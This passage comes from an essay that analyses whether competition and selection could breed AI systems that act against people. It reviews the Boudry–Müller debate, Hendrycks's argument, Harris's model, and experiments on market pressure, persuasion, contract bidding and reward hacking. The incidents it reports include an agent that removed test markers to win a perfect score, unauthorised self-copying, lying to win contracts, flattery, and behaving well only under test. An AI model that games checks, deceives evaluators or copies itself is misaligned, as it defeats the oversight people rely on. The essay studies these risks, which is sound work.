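| Also learn, closing a tenth of the gap in each generation, and pass on what they learn (Lamarckian) | 22 |
| Also try out one new variant of themselves in each generation before learning (agent-directed) | 6.2 |

In another version of the model, the agents judge their variants by a faulty standard. Trying more variants then only leads them to the wrong behaviour sooner, while their scores keep improving. Natural selection eventually corrects the population, because individuals with the right behaviour leave more descendants, but this can be very slow. Nor is this correction reassuring about AI, because the "right" behaviour in the model is whatever leaves the most descendants, which may be quite different from what people want.

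Boudry and Friederich suspect that blind selection is losing its importance on Earth. People already control the breeding of their livestock, and superintelligent machines would have even less reason to leave their future to such a clumsy process. This is a fair objection to Hendrycks's mechanism, but it isn't very reassuring for humans, because systems that planned their own successors would have taken control of AI reproduction away from us. If several such systems had different plans, the ones whose plans worked best would still leave the most successors.

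### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry brought the debate to a much larger audience on 20 April 2026, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published their article on evolvable AI. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standard of fitness and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without people directing it. This is nearly the same as the distinction between domesticated and feral. The two sides disagree about how close AI is to moving from breeder to ecosystem scenarios, and whether breeding is safe in the meantime.

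One example from Müller and colleagues is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that keeps an archive of coding agents. It selects an agent, uses a language model to write a new version, and tests that version on programming problems. Versions that do well can become parents of later versions. Because the agents get better at coding, they also get better at producing agents, and Müller and colleagues see this as "edging closer" to an ecosystem.

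Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that people chose the programming problems, so people still decide which agents reproduce. That seems correct, but people can control the test without controlling the result. Lo and Zhao mention that one of the machine's agents got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect a certain kind of error, without fixing the error. A breeder who kept that agent would have fully controlled its reproduction, but would have selected for cheating on the test instead of fixing the error.

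Müller and colleagues also object that the comparison with domestic animals is too comforting. Farmers bred cows for milk and maize for bigger plants, and neither trait helped the cow or the maize to escape. Developers breed AI for intelligence, and humans were able to control domestic animals because they were more intelligent. Boudry answers that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The example is weak because skill at chess is of no use outside chess, whereas an agent that can write software and operate computers has some of the skills it would need to escape. Boudry is right that being able to escape doesn't give a system any tendency to do so, but breeding for intelligence makes a system with that tendency, however it arose, harder to stop.

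Anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published its parameters, so a model may have many breeders. Müller and colleagues say that the result "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". A company may select for docility, but a social media platform may then select for whatever holds people's attention, and a criminal for skill at breaking into computers. Boudry replies that thousands of separate farmers produced the crops and dog breeds of the Middle Ages, and that nobody calls this blind selection. He adds that if different people want different things, AI systems are less likely to converge on a single dangerous type.

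Both have a point. AI systems are still bred when many people do the breeding, but no single breeder can decide what the whole population will be like. The variety that Boudry finds reassuring also gives selection more differences to act on if some systems go feral.

Boudry condensed his essay into a letter to PNAS, *Domesticated, Not Feral* (2026), in which he said their estimate of how near the danger is was "overstated". Müller, Steels and Szathmáry answered him on 2 July in *Reply to Boudry* (2026). Quillette published a version for general readers, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026).

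Müller and colleagues began with the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. They argue that we should act on the worst outcome that experts consider possible, since some experts think AI could cause the collapse of human society.

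Boudry replies in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can also cause deaths. Fear of nuclear power led countries to burn more fossil fuel, and the smoke caused tens of thousands of early deaths. During the pandemic, several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine because of blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve a special rule, but doubts that machine learning experts are the right people to judge what AI systems will want.

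The Rio wording covers cost-effective measures, so it doesn't rule out considering what a measure would sacrifice. A ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves would probably sacrifice very little, and Boudry supports one. His objection is much stronger against a general halt to AI research, which would mean giving up a great deal.

Müller and colleagues also reply that even careful breeding can go wrong, because tests of complex AI systems will inevitably be "phenotypic": developers can observe what a system does but can't fully work out from its parameters what it would do in other situations. Such tests are bad at finding rare failures. If a system passes 10,000 tests without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a system performing a million tasks a day would fail about 300 times a day.

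Boudry concedes this, but says the same was true of all breeding until recently. Dog breeders knew nothing about genes and managed well by keeping the dogs they liked. However, a breeder's occasional mistake did limited harm. A vicious dog might bite several people before its owner put it down, but it couldn't make a thousand copies of itself overnight, as an AI system might.

An AI system might also behave well only because it has recognised a test. Boudry and Friederich think this worry is close to circular, since a system would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness. That may be true of deliberate deceit, but selection could produce the same behaviour without it. Boudry says that a moth with misleading patterns on its wings has no idea what it is doing. Similarly, if some systems happened to behave better in tests than in use, developers would keep more of them, even if none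 had a motive to deceive. Boudry and Friederich argue more convincingly that such a trait would have to build up over many generations without developers noticing and selecting against it. Whether that could happen depends on how good the tests are, which brings the argument back to Müller's point.

The last disagreement is about how near the danger is. AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation in tests. Müller and colleagues admit that evolution didn't produce this ability, but say it allows for a transition to the ecosystem scenario. Self-copying isn't enough by itself, since identical copies don't evolve. A feral population would need heritable differences between copies, and it would have to keep finding computers to run on while people tried to remove it. Boudry thinks feral AI is bound to appear at some point, through accident or malice, but he doesn't think current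 methods are bringing us close to it.

Boudry also doubts that feral AI would be a catastrophe. Computer viruses and antivirus software have been adapting to each other for decades without a disaster, parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and well-behaved AI systems could hunt down the feral ones. The parasite example isn't very convincing, because a parasite that kills all its hosts has nowhere left to live, whereas machines might eventually manage without people. Müller's side expects ordinary competition to cause trouble. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that AI and humanity share resources, so an efficient self-replicator will "sooner or later" divert some that we need to survive. But that will happen only if nothing stops the replicator first, and the well-behaved systems Boudry mentions might stop it.

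### Keeping reproduction in human hands

Both sides agree that feral AI would be dangerous, so they agree on the most important precaution, human control over how AI systems reproduce. The obvious way to achieve this is to prevent any system from starting another copy of itself without human approval. Müller and colleagues want this control to be centralised, and according to the HUN-REN announcement it must be "absolute and complete".

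They also propose that developers treat parts of models as genetic material. These include adapters (small files that change how a model behaves), fine-tunes (models trained further for a particular purpose), and merges (models made by combining the parameters of several others). Each can carry a trait from one system to another, so a regulator who tracked only the original models would miss a lot of inheritance.

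Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, support this but think that regulators need something they can measure. In their view the question to ask of an AI system is "Can this system become a lineage?", and they would assess five properties:

1. **Replication.** Can the system start new copies of itself?
2. **Inheritance.** Do its prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one copy to the next?
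3. **Variation.** Can it, for example, rewrite or retrain itself, or merge with other systems?
4. **Selection.** Do rewards, test scores, sales or success at evading controls affect which versions survive?
5. **Access.** Can it reach browsers, cloud computers, robots or the workings of an institution?

Developers of high-impact systems would keep records of ancestry, as breeders keep pedigrees. They could release a system only if it passed shutdown tests in unfamiliar conditions and couldn't acquire cloud computers for itself or deploy itself unsupervised. Each variant would also need to carry a signature that its developer could revoke.

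Rana and Singh illustrate the urgency with Continual Harness, a method by which an agent improves its own prompt, skills and memory during a single long run. But many useful agents already keep memories, write their own tools, have access to the internet and stay in use only if customers like them, which gives them four of the five properties. Unless regulators restricted most agents, their choice of which to restrict would depend almost entirely on the first property, and Rana and Singh don't propose a numerical threshold for any of the other four.

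Revocable signatures are also hard to enforce. They work when developers cooperate and computers check them. But once someone publishes a model's parameters, anyone with a copy can run the model on a machine that doesn't check signatures, and nobody can recall every copy. Rules about cloud computing might still catch a system that needs a lot of computing power, but probably not a small one.

The most serious difficulty, which Müller and colleagues warn about, is that any control which isn't fully effective will select for the ability to get round it, as antibiotics have selected for resistant bacteria. Suppose that, in the invented population of loose and strict agents, developers correct 10 per cent of the loose agents in each generation, which is enough to eliminate them. Then a new kind of loose agent appears that behaves well in tests, so developers catch only 1 per cent of these agents.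 If the new kind starts as one agent in 10,000, it will make up half of the population after about 110 generations and will settle at 89 per cent.

Imperfect control can still be worth having. Boudry mentions smallpox as the only human disease that people have eradicated, and they did it without vaccinating everyone. It was enough that each case led, on average, to less than one new case. Limits on AI could succeed in the same way if people removed unauthorised copies faster than those copies could multiply. But the smallpox virus never evolved resistance to the vaccine, while bacteria have become resistant to one antibiotic after another. Software can change faster than either, and by design, so bacteria are probably the better comparison.

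## Would competition favour AIs that act against human interests?

Hendrycks thinks it would. He expects the AI systems that spread most to be selfish in the evolutionary sense, meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense, whatever their intentions. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a cattle parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a cow is likely to eat it. Another is male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males because a lioness without young cubs is readier to mate. Hendrycks cites an estimate that such killings cause a quarter of cub deaths. The lions aren't malicious, but a gene for kindness to every cub would soon disappear because the killers would have more offspring.

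He uses the word "selfish" very broadly. He says that an AI system is often behaving selfishly when it takes over a task and leaves someone jobless, but a combine harvester also replaces workers. Showing that AI systems will be selfish in this sense therefore wouldn't prove much. The important question is whether the traits that help a system spread also lead it to harm people.

### Why breaking rules might pay

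An agent that is free to break the law can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and it can also break the law when doing so helps it, even if it seldom does. Hendrycks concludes that agents with weaker constraints will generally do better.

Suppose a legal plan would earn a company 100 and an illegal one 130, and that the fine for the illegal plan is 500. If the authorities catch one offender in ten, the illegal plan earns 80 on average, so even an unscrupulous agent will choose the legal one. If they catch one in twenty, the illegal plan earns 105, and the unscrupulous agent has an advantage. A fine of more than 600 would remove that advantage. The benefit of loose constraints therefore depends on the police and the courts as well as on the agent.

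The argument also depends on nobody treating an agent differently because of its constraints, but people often value constraints in those they deal with. A shop would rather employ a cashier who never steals than one who steals only when it's safe. An agent that couldn't cheat might win customers for the same reason, provided they could distinguish it from one that could.

Hendrycks doubts that they always can, and thinks training could make the problem worse. People reward a model for answers they believe are true, so when they are mistaken, they reward it for repeating their mistake. A system that tells users what they want to hear may then spread faster than one that serves them better.

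He also expects systems that are hard to switch off to last longer. Suppose that each year owners retire 20 per cent of the AI systems that are easy to remove, but only 5 per cent of those that have become part of a company's daily operations. After ten years, 11 per cent of the easily removed systems will remain, compared with 60 per cent of the others. This can happen without any system resisting removal. Some banks still run decades-old programs, which have no goals, because replacing them is so troublesome. But an AI system could strengthen the effect by persuading its owner that having an off switch makes the system less reliable.

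In lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) concluded that "some amount of misalignment is inevitable given natural selection". His reasons don't support so strong a conclusion, because each advantage he cites for misaligned AIs could be smaller than the penalty that people impose for it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also distinguishes undesirable capabilities, which are things a system can do, from undesirable dispositions, which are things it tends to do. Competition will almost certainly favour the ability to persuade people, because advertisers will pay for it, but few users would knowingly pay for a system disposed to mislead them.

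### Why altruism might not extend to humans

Natural selection has also produced a lot of altruism. Vampire bats give blood to hungry companions, and people give money to strangers. Hendrycks accepts this, but thinks the mechanisms that produced it are unlikely to make AI systems altruistic towards humans and could backfire.

He begins with an argument from the biologist John Maynard Smith. A population of altruists does well until a selfish member appears who accepts help but gives none. That member leaves more offspring than the others, so selfishness spreads, even if everyone ends up worse off. Altruism can last only if enough of its benefits go to other altruists.

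In families, kinship has this effect. The biologist William Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives can spread if

r × b > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative (both measured in offspring), and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is a half, so the gene can spread if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Between an AI system and a human r is effectively zero, so no benefit is large enough. Between two exact copies of a model r is 1, and helping pays whenever the benefit exceeds the cost at all. Kinship would therefore tend to make AI systems help one another, perhaps against us. It's true that they learn from human writing and so inherit a lot of human culture. But this protects people only if kindness to humans is among the things they inherit, and if being kind doesn't make them spread more slowly.

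Unrelated animals can still exchange favours if they expect to meet again. This is direct reciprocity, and it pays to keep cooperating if

w × b > c

where w is the chance of another meeting, b is now the value of the favour that the helper gets back, and c is the cost of helping. People need one another, so b is usually large, as it was for Butler's machines. Hendrycks expects AI systems eventually to manage without human help, and b would then fall towards zero.

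Helping might also become cheaper, since a very rich AI economy could perhaps support every human being with a tiny part of its income. That would be reassuring if the systems were already kind and nothing was selecting among them, but selection can favour systems that avoid even a tiny expense. If unkind systems grew only 0.1 per cent faster in each generation, they would outnumber an initially equal population of kind ones by about 22,000 to one after 10,000 generations.

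Indirect reciprocity works through reputation. People help strangers partly because onlookers prefer to deal with those who help. This might protect humans for longer, because an AI system that betrayed its human partners would give other AI systems a reason to distrust it. But the other systems might care only about how it treated AI systems, just as people have often judged a man by how he treats his neighbours and ignored how he treats his cattle. Hendrycks also points out that a person can keep up only 100 to 200 meaningful relationships, whereas an AI system might keep up millions. AI systems could well find one another more rewarding partners than humans.

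Groups of cooperators may also beat groups of cheats, even if cheats do better than cooperators within each group. One objection to *AI and Evolution*, an online summary of Hendrycks's paper, is that he underrates this effect, since groups of altruistic AI systems could defeat selfish groups. Perhaps they could, but they would only need to be altruistic towards one another. Ants, for example, cooperate within a colony and go to war with other colonies. Hendrycks thinks that once AI systems surpass people at every mental task, groups made up only of AI systems will outperform mixed groups, which he compares to a jury of adults and toddlers. The objection is stronger if the competing groups are companies or countries, because these include people. A company whose AI systems cheat its staff may lose to one whose systems don't, at least while companies need staff.

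Morality and reason might still lead AI systems to help humans. People sometimes help others who can never help them back, including animals, because they think it's right. Some philosophers hold that reasoning leads us to do this because we realise that our own interests aren't special. An AI system could fully understand that argument and still not act on it. In a Carnegie Mellon study reported by SciTechDaily, language models that could reason cooperated less than models that couldn't. An AI system that did act on the argument might also be dangerous, if it impartially concluded that the interests of a trillion AI systems outweighed those of eight billion humans.

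Hendrycks is probably right that these mechanisms wouldn't reliably protect us from AI systems that evolved on their own. Müller and colleagues likewise expect cheating, parasitism and deception wherever programs copy themselves outside human control. But the mechanisms matter less under breeding, which has made guide dogs helpful to people they aren't related to. As long as people control which AI systems get copied, the outcome depends heavily on which ones they want to buy.

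### Can markets select for safety?

Boudry and Friederich argue that even fierce competition can select for safety, citing nuclear power as well as airlines. A company whose reactor melts down loses the reactor, and its rivals may suffer too. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants, because an accident at any plant could threaten the whole industry.

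Boudry applied the same reasoning to chatbots in an article for Human Progress. He argued that the pressures on AI mostly favour "the opposite of selfishness", because customers want friendly and accurate systems. When a chatbot encourages suicide or urges users to leave their spouses, its maker hurries to correct it.

Hendrycks thinks competition has been eroding safety instead. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, taught itself chess by playing against itself, and became much stronger than Deep Blue and much harder to understand. Developers accepted less transparency in exchange for better performance. This is good evidence that they will give up a safeguard if losing it does them no immediate harm. It's weaker evidence that products became more harmful, because AlphaZero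 was no danger to anyone.

Sellers lose business over some of the harms they cause but not others, so both sides can find examples. The difference seems to depend mostly on whether buyers can see the harm and whether they suffer it themselves.

| | The buyer suffers the harm | Other people suffer the harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The buyer can see it** | An agent deletes its customer's files | A criminal uses an agent to commit fraud |
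| **The buyer can't easily see it** | A chatbot flatters its user into a bad decision | Many companies each hand a few more decisions to AI, and people gradually lose control |

Boudry and Friederich's argument is strongest in the case of the deleted files, because customers will complain and leave, which gives the developer a strong reason to fix the fault. In the fraud case, the buyer wants the harmful behaviour, so competition makes it worse unless the law prevents it.

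Flattery is harder to deal with because its victims often enjoy it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) agrees with Boudry and Friederich that nothing in the selection of AI would give it a desire to dominate. Selection for usefulness should make it submissive, "slavishly pleasing its users". But the paper also describes people who developed psychosis or killed themselves after chatbots encouraged their delusions, so even a thoroughly obedient system can act against its user's interests.

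Much useful work has a similar problem because buyers don't check it. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) expect poor agents to struggle where customers verify the results, but note that in some fields customers can't check or don't bother to.

Even aviation safety depends on more than the market. Boeing developed its 737 MAX under pressure from Airbus and left a new piece of flight-control software out of the pilots' manual. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Investigators traced the crashes to the software, regulators grounded the plane, and Boeing had to redesign the system. Competition had encouraged a dangerous decision, and it took public institutions to expose it. They could do so because people could still investigate and respond after the crashes. If AI displaced humanity, people would by definition have lost the power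 to correct the mistake.

### Harris's model of self-designing AIs

The economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks's paper has no model. Hendrycks wrote it for a wide audience and argued mostly in words, which makes it hard to tell which assumptions his conclusion depends on. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, has since modelled one part of the problem.

In Harris's model, AI programs design their successors, and people decide how much computing power to give each program's descendants, which is the program's fitness. People therefore control which designs multiply, but not which designs the programs propose. The possible designs form a branching tree, where each program leads to the successors it might design, each with a certain probability. The process only moves outwards along the branches, because there are so many possible programs that a line of them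 will practically never return to an earlier design. Harris calculates that the number of possible programs that would fit in a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.

A program's own fitness is a poor predictor of how its descendants will do. Harris measures their success by the "lineage exponent", which is the average factor by which the program's whole line of descendants multiplies per generation in the long run. Suppose program A has a fitness of 3, but it and its descendants design only programs with a fitness of 1. Program B has a fitness of 1, but it and its descendants design only programs with a fitness of 2. After one generation, A has 3 descendants and B has 1. After ten generations, A's line still has 3 members and B's has 512. B's line takes over because its lineage exponent is 2, while A's is 1. Competition among self-designing AIs would therefore favour the programs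 that were best at designing good designers.

Harris shows that fitness need not rise over time in such a world. In the simplest counterexample, each program designs exactly one kind of successor, and each successor is less fit than its parent. Selection can't prevent this decline, because there is never more than one kind of program to select from. Fisher's theorem guarantees that fitness rises only when there is no mutation, and these programs redesign themselves completely in every generation. A temporary fall in fitness might even be useful if a less fit program were a necessary step towards a much fitter one.

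To guarantee improvement, Harris adds a "locking condition". Every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only makes more locked copies. A company would do something similar if it always kept its old versions running while it tried new ones. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness will approach the highest value that any reachable program can have. This is because locked copies of a nearly ideal program keep multiplying at nearly the highest possible rate, and everything worse falls behind. Without an upper limit, the guarantee fails because ever-fitter programs can keep outgrowing the locked ones, and many of the fitter programs' offspring may be useless.

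The most important result for Hendrycks's argument concerns deception. Harris supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of what it earns through ability and what it earns by deceiving the people who evaluate it, and that the two traits pass to successors independently. With locking and an upper limit, both parts then rise to their highest reachable values. Deception persists alongside ability because the fittest program has as much as possible of both.

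Here is an example with invented numbers. High ability contributes 1.5 to fitness and low ability contributes 1.0. Deception adds 0.2, and honesty adds nothing. The population begins with equal numbers of four kinds of program, and each kind makes exact copies of itself:

| Kind of program | Fitness | Share at the start | After 10 generations | After 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able and deceptive | 1.7 | 25% | 75.7% | 92.4% |
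| Able and honest | 1.5 | 25% | 21.6% | 7.6% |
| Less able and deceptive | 1.2 | 25% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| Less able and honest | 1.0 | 25% | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |

Nearly every program in this example is now able, so the evaluators might be pleased with their work. Ability matters more to them than deception does, and it spreads faster. But deception also spreads, from half of the population to more than nine-tenths.

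Harris advises rewarding objective performance, such as success at a well-defined computing task, and relying less on human judgement. If the evaluators in the example switch to a test that deception can't influence, nearly all the programs will be able after 20 generations, but half will still be deceptive, because the test neither rewards nor penalises deception. If the evaluators can also detect enough deception to reduce a deceiver's fitness by 0.1, about 80 per cent of the able programs will be honest after 20 generations, and the share will keep rising. Objective tests would therefore work best alongside some way of detecting deception.

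Harris admits that programs may still find ways to score well without doing what people want. Alignment tests could fail too. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, models beliefs whose test scores can differ from their true effects on the world. In this model, repeated testing can make deceptive beliefs universal in a population. People also want many things from AI that no objective test can measure, such as good advice about a marriage.

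The paper also warns that even if almost every program approaches the highest possible fitness, the population may still be catastrophic for humans if a single bad program can do unlimited damage. If one program in a million started a war, the average over all of them would hardly change.

The deception result also depends on adding the two parts of fitness. If evaluators gave marks out of ten and a capable, honest program already got ten, it would gain nothing by lying. Deception helps a program most on tasks that are too hard for the evaluators to judge, and AI systems are doing more and more of these.

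As Harris says, the model leaves out a great deal. Its programs don't communicate, form alliances or respond to what people do, and people don't respond to them. One line of programs can't borrow code from another, although real developers do this constantly. People also keep control of all the computing power, so the model can't describe AI systems that have gone feral. Harris proves that deception will spread alongside ability if deceiving evaluators gives a program more descendants and his other assumptions hold. Hendrycks's argument also requires that deception has this effect in practice, which a theorem can't establish.

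### Danger without selfishness

Boudry would reject the further claim. He argues in his reply to Müller and colleagues that deception in biology benefits the deceiver, whose genes are more likely to spread if it succeeds. A deployed language model gets no such benefit, Boudry says, because its propagation doesn't depend on whether it deceives anyone. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who points out that developers select parameters, designs and training procedures, and that whole systems don't struggle to survive.

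This is a good reason not to imagine a chatbot scheming to benefit its descendants, but Harris's result could still hold because selection can spread deceptive behaviour without any motive. For example, a developer may reuse a training procedure because its models got high ratings from users they had flattered.

Grant Ramsey, a philosopher at KU Leuven, and Juncheng Tao reject the emphasis on selfishness. They still think evolutionary AI is dangerous, and Pilgrim and colleagues list their 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science*, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, among those that warn of AI evolving in uncontrolled ways.

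There is a good case for separating selfishness from danger. Selfishness isn't sufficient for danger, because a system that spreads by being excellent at its job may take work from its rivals without doing anyone serious harm. Nor is selfishness necessary for danger. When Pilgrim and colleagues let language model agents compete in a simulated market that charged them for the length of their answers, the surviving agents wrote less and got far more sums wrong. The agents didn't know about the charge and received no feedback, so they could not have been pursuing their own advantage. Accuracy fell because the market favoured short answers, while the model needed to write out its working to get the sums right.

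Someone looking for selfish motives in those agents would have found only instructions such as "You are a silent calculator". Predicting the harm would have required knowing what the market charged for and which other traits would change as a result.

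## What have experiments with competing AI systems found?

Pilgrim and colleagues found the silent calculators in the most direct test so far of whether a market can change AI systems by natural selection. They set up populations that met Lewontin's conditions, then read the instructions that survived. Other researchers have trained models to win over audiences, let agents rewrite their own instructions after bidding for a contract, and observed cheating spread from one agent to another. Competition often produced behaviour that nobody had asked for, though some effects were small and some models hardly changed.

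### A market for arithmetic

Each population had 20 agents that ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, or standing instructions. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and had to submit a number. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer and could write at any length. In the other, wrong answers carried no fine, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of one) they wrote. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the population. To replace each one, the experimenters picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that survivor's prompt "with variation". The rewriting model had no more information about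 the market than the agents had.

The two markets were about equally harsh at the start. In the first round agents got 37 per cent of the sums right and wrote about 310 tokens each. At that rate a typical agent would lose roughly 210 units a round in either market and go bankrupt in its fifth round. After 25 rounds, though, the populations had moved in opposite directions. These are averages over ten runs of each condition:

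| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The neutral condition is needed because the model that rewrites the prompts may introduce its own bias. If it tends to add advice such as "work step by step", accuracy will rise even if accurate agents leave no more descendants than inaccurate ones. In this condition, Pilgrim and colleagues ran populations with no payments and no bankruptcies. Each round they removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of other randomly chosen agents. The selection term in the Price equation then averages zero, so any steady change must come from transmission.

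Accuracy in the neutral populations drifted up to 67 per cent. The rise wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (p = 0.117), but it was before correction (p = 0.039), and with only ten runs, the corrected result doesn't rule out a real drift. If the drift was real, it could account for about half of the improvement in the market with fines. Selection still improved accuracy in that market, since 94 per cent was significantly higher than 67, but the team couldn't attribute the longer answers there to selection.

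In the market that charged for tokens, selection opposed any such drift and easily overcame it. In eight of the ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition. But the population hadn't finished adapting. An answer of 160 tokens costs 60 units more than it earns, so the average agent was still losing money in the last round.

### Correlated traits

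Accuracy fell in that market because it was correlated with length, not because the market rewarded wrong answers. Traits are correlated in this sense when they share an underlying mechanism, so selection on one also changes the other. Here the mechanism was the written working, which uses tokens and makes the answer more reliable. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and tokens was 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, so it came from the model and not from the markets.

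The Price equation shows why this is enough. Suppose an agent's relative fitness falls in a straight line as its answers get longer:

w = a − b × length

The selection term for accuracy is then:

Cov(w, accuracy) = −b × Cov(length, accuracy)

The formula for fitness does not include accuracy, but length and accuracy have a positive covariance, so selection against length also lowers accuracy.

The fairly obvious remedy here is for a market to charge for wrong answers as well as for tokens. It's harder to guard against correlations that nobody knows about. For example, Pilgrim and colleagues mention the discovery that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways, which few people would have predicted from the training material.

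The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. It used one model and one kind of sum, and the team had adjusted the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction during a pilot. The agents never communicated or traded.

### Competing for an audience

Selection can also act on a model's parameters. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for shoppers, voters and social media users. A model wrote two messages about the same product, election candidate or news story. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different personalities, who each commented on the messages and chose one. The model then trained on the winning message. In a second version, it also learned to predict the simulated people's comments.

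After this second kind of training, the models won between 50.5 and 57.5 per cent of contests against their untrained selves. GPT-4o, which El and Zou had checked against human judges, then looked for harmful content. The figures are the percentage of messages in which it found some:

| Harmful content | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation of a product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
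| Disinformation in elections | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

El and Zou correctly report a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, which amounts to about three more posts in every hundred. Still, harmful content increased fairly consistently, in 18 of 20 comparisons across both training methods, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Three extra false posts in a hundred would also matter a good deal if a model wrote millions of posts.

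Both exceptions are for Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell while Llama became more popular. So a model could win over this audience without making more things up. Qwen's sales pitches don't fit a simple pattern either, because they became more misleading while winning almost no extra customers. El and Zou mainly compared the trained models with untrained ones. Like Pilgrim's neutral condition, training on randomly chosen messages would have shown how much of the change came from competition and how much from the training itself.

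Simulated shoppers may not resemble real ones, so El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales pitches. People chose the trained Llama's pitch over the untrained one's in 520 of 925 cases (56 per cent). Training therefore made the pitches modestly more persuasive to people too.

### Bidding for contracts

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave agents a stronger reason to lie. In their "Bidding Arena", two agents compete for a contract from a client who sees only what they say. Each has a private profile listing its true abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o played the client and, separately, an auditor who read the profiles and counted the false claims. The study used 50 scenarios and six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max.

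After a bidding session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. When those instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception, this helped every model to win:

| Measure | Range across the six models before rewriting | Range after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | 2–10% | 20–48% |
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Turns containing deception | 36–64% | 48–78% |

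The agents were lying in most sessions before they had rewritten anything, so it would be more accurate to say that the experiment increased deception than to call this the spontaneous emergence of deception, as Ying and colleagues do. It's unclear how much the extra lies helped. When the researchers explicitly permitted agents to deceive, without any rewriting, the agents lied in more of their turns but still won no more than 12 per cent of contracts. The agents that did rewrite must have learned something besides lying more often, perhaps which claims this client found convincing.

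In another version, Ying and colleagues steered the agents' reflections towards honesty. Gemini then won every contract, with deception in about 40 per cent of its turns, about half its rate without guidance. But the auditor counted more than five false claims per session from Gemini and Kimi, another of the models, after honesty guidance, compared with just under four from agents without it. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as a sign that honesty takes more rhetorical effort. However, the number counts falsehoods, so the agents guided towards honesty seem to have made more false claims while deceiving in fewer turns.

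Deceptive strategies also transferred better to new work than honest ones. The researchers took strategies developed in one scenario and tried them in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every contract with strategies developed under encouragement to deceive, whereas Qwen's honesty-guided strategy won 67 per cent. This makes sense, because an agent that falsely claims it can do anything doesn't have to fit its pitch to the job, as a truthful agent does. The honest strategy still did far better than agents that hadn't adapted at all, which won 11 to 22 per cent.

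The results fit Harris's theorem that deception spreads alongside ability when it is advantageous, but the arena removes most of the reasons it might not be. The winner never has to do the work, the client can't check references or warn other clients, and nobody sues. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation may miss the effects of reputation over time, and those effects keep contractors roughly honest in most trades.

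The paper's claim that deception is an "evolutionarily stable strategy" also goes beyond the evidence. Biologists use the term for a strategy that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone follows it. Testing this would require a population of deceivers, a few honest newcomers, and enough generations to see whether the newcomers spread. In the Bidding Arena, each agent revised its instructions once and successful agents left no copies, so the process was closer to individual learning than to natural selection.

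### Cheating as a meme

Behaviour can also spread through a population without reproduction. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, none of which changed its parameters or left offspring. The agents wrote computer programs, and each program faced one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could honestly submit correct code or report the fault, or it could break its instructions by writing code designed to pass the faulty test.

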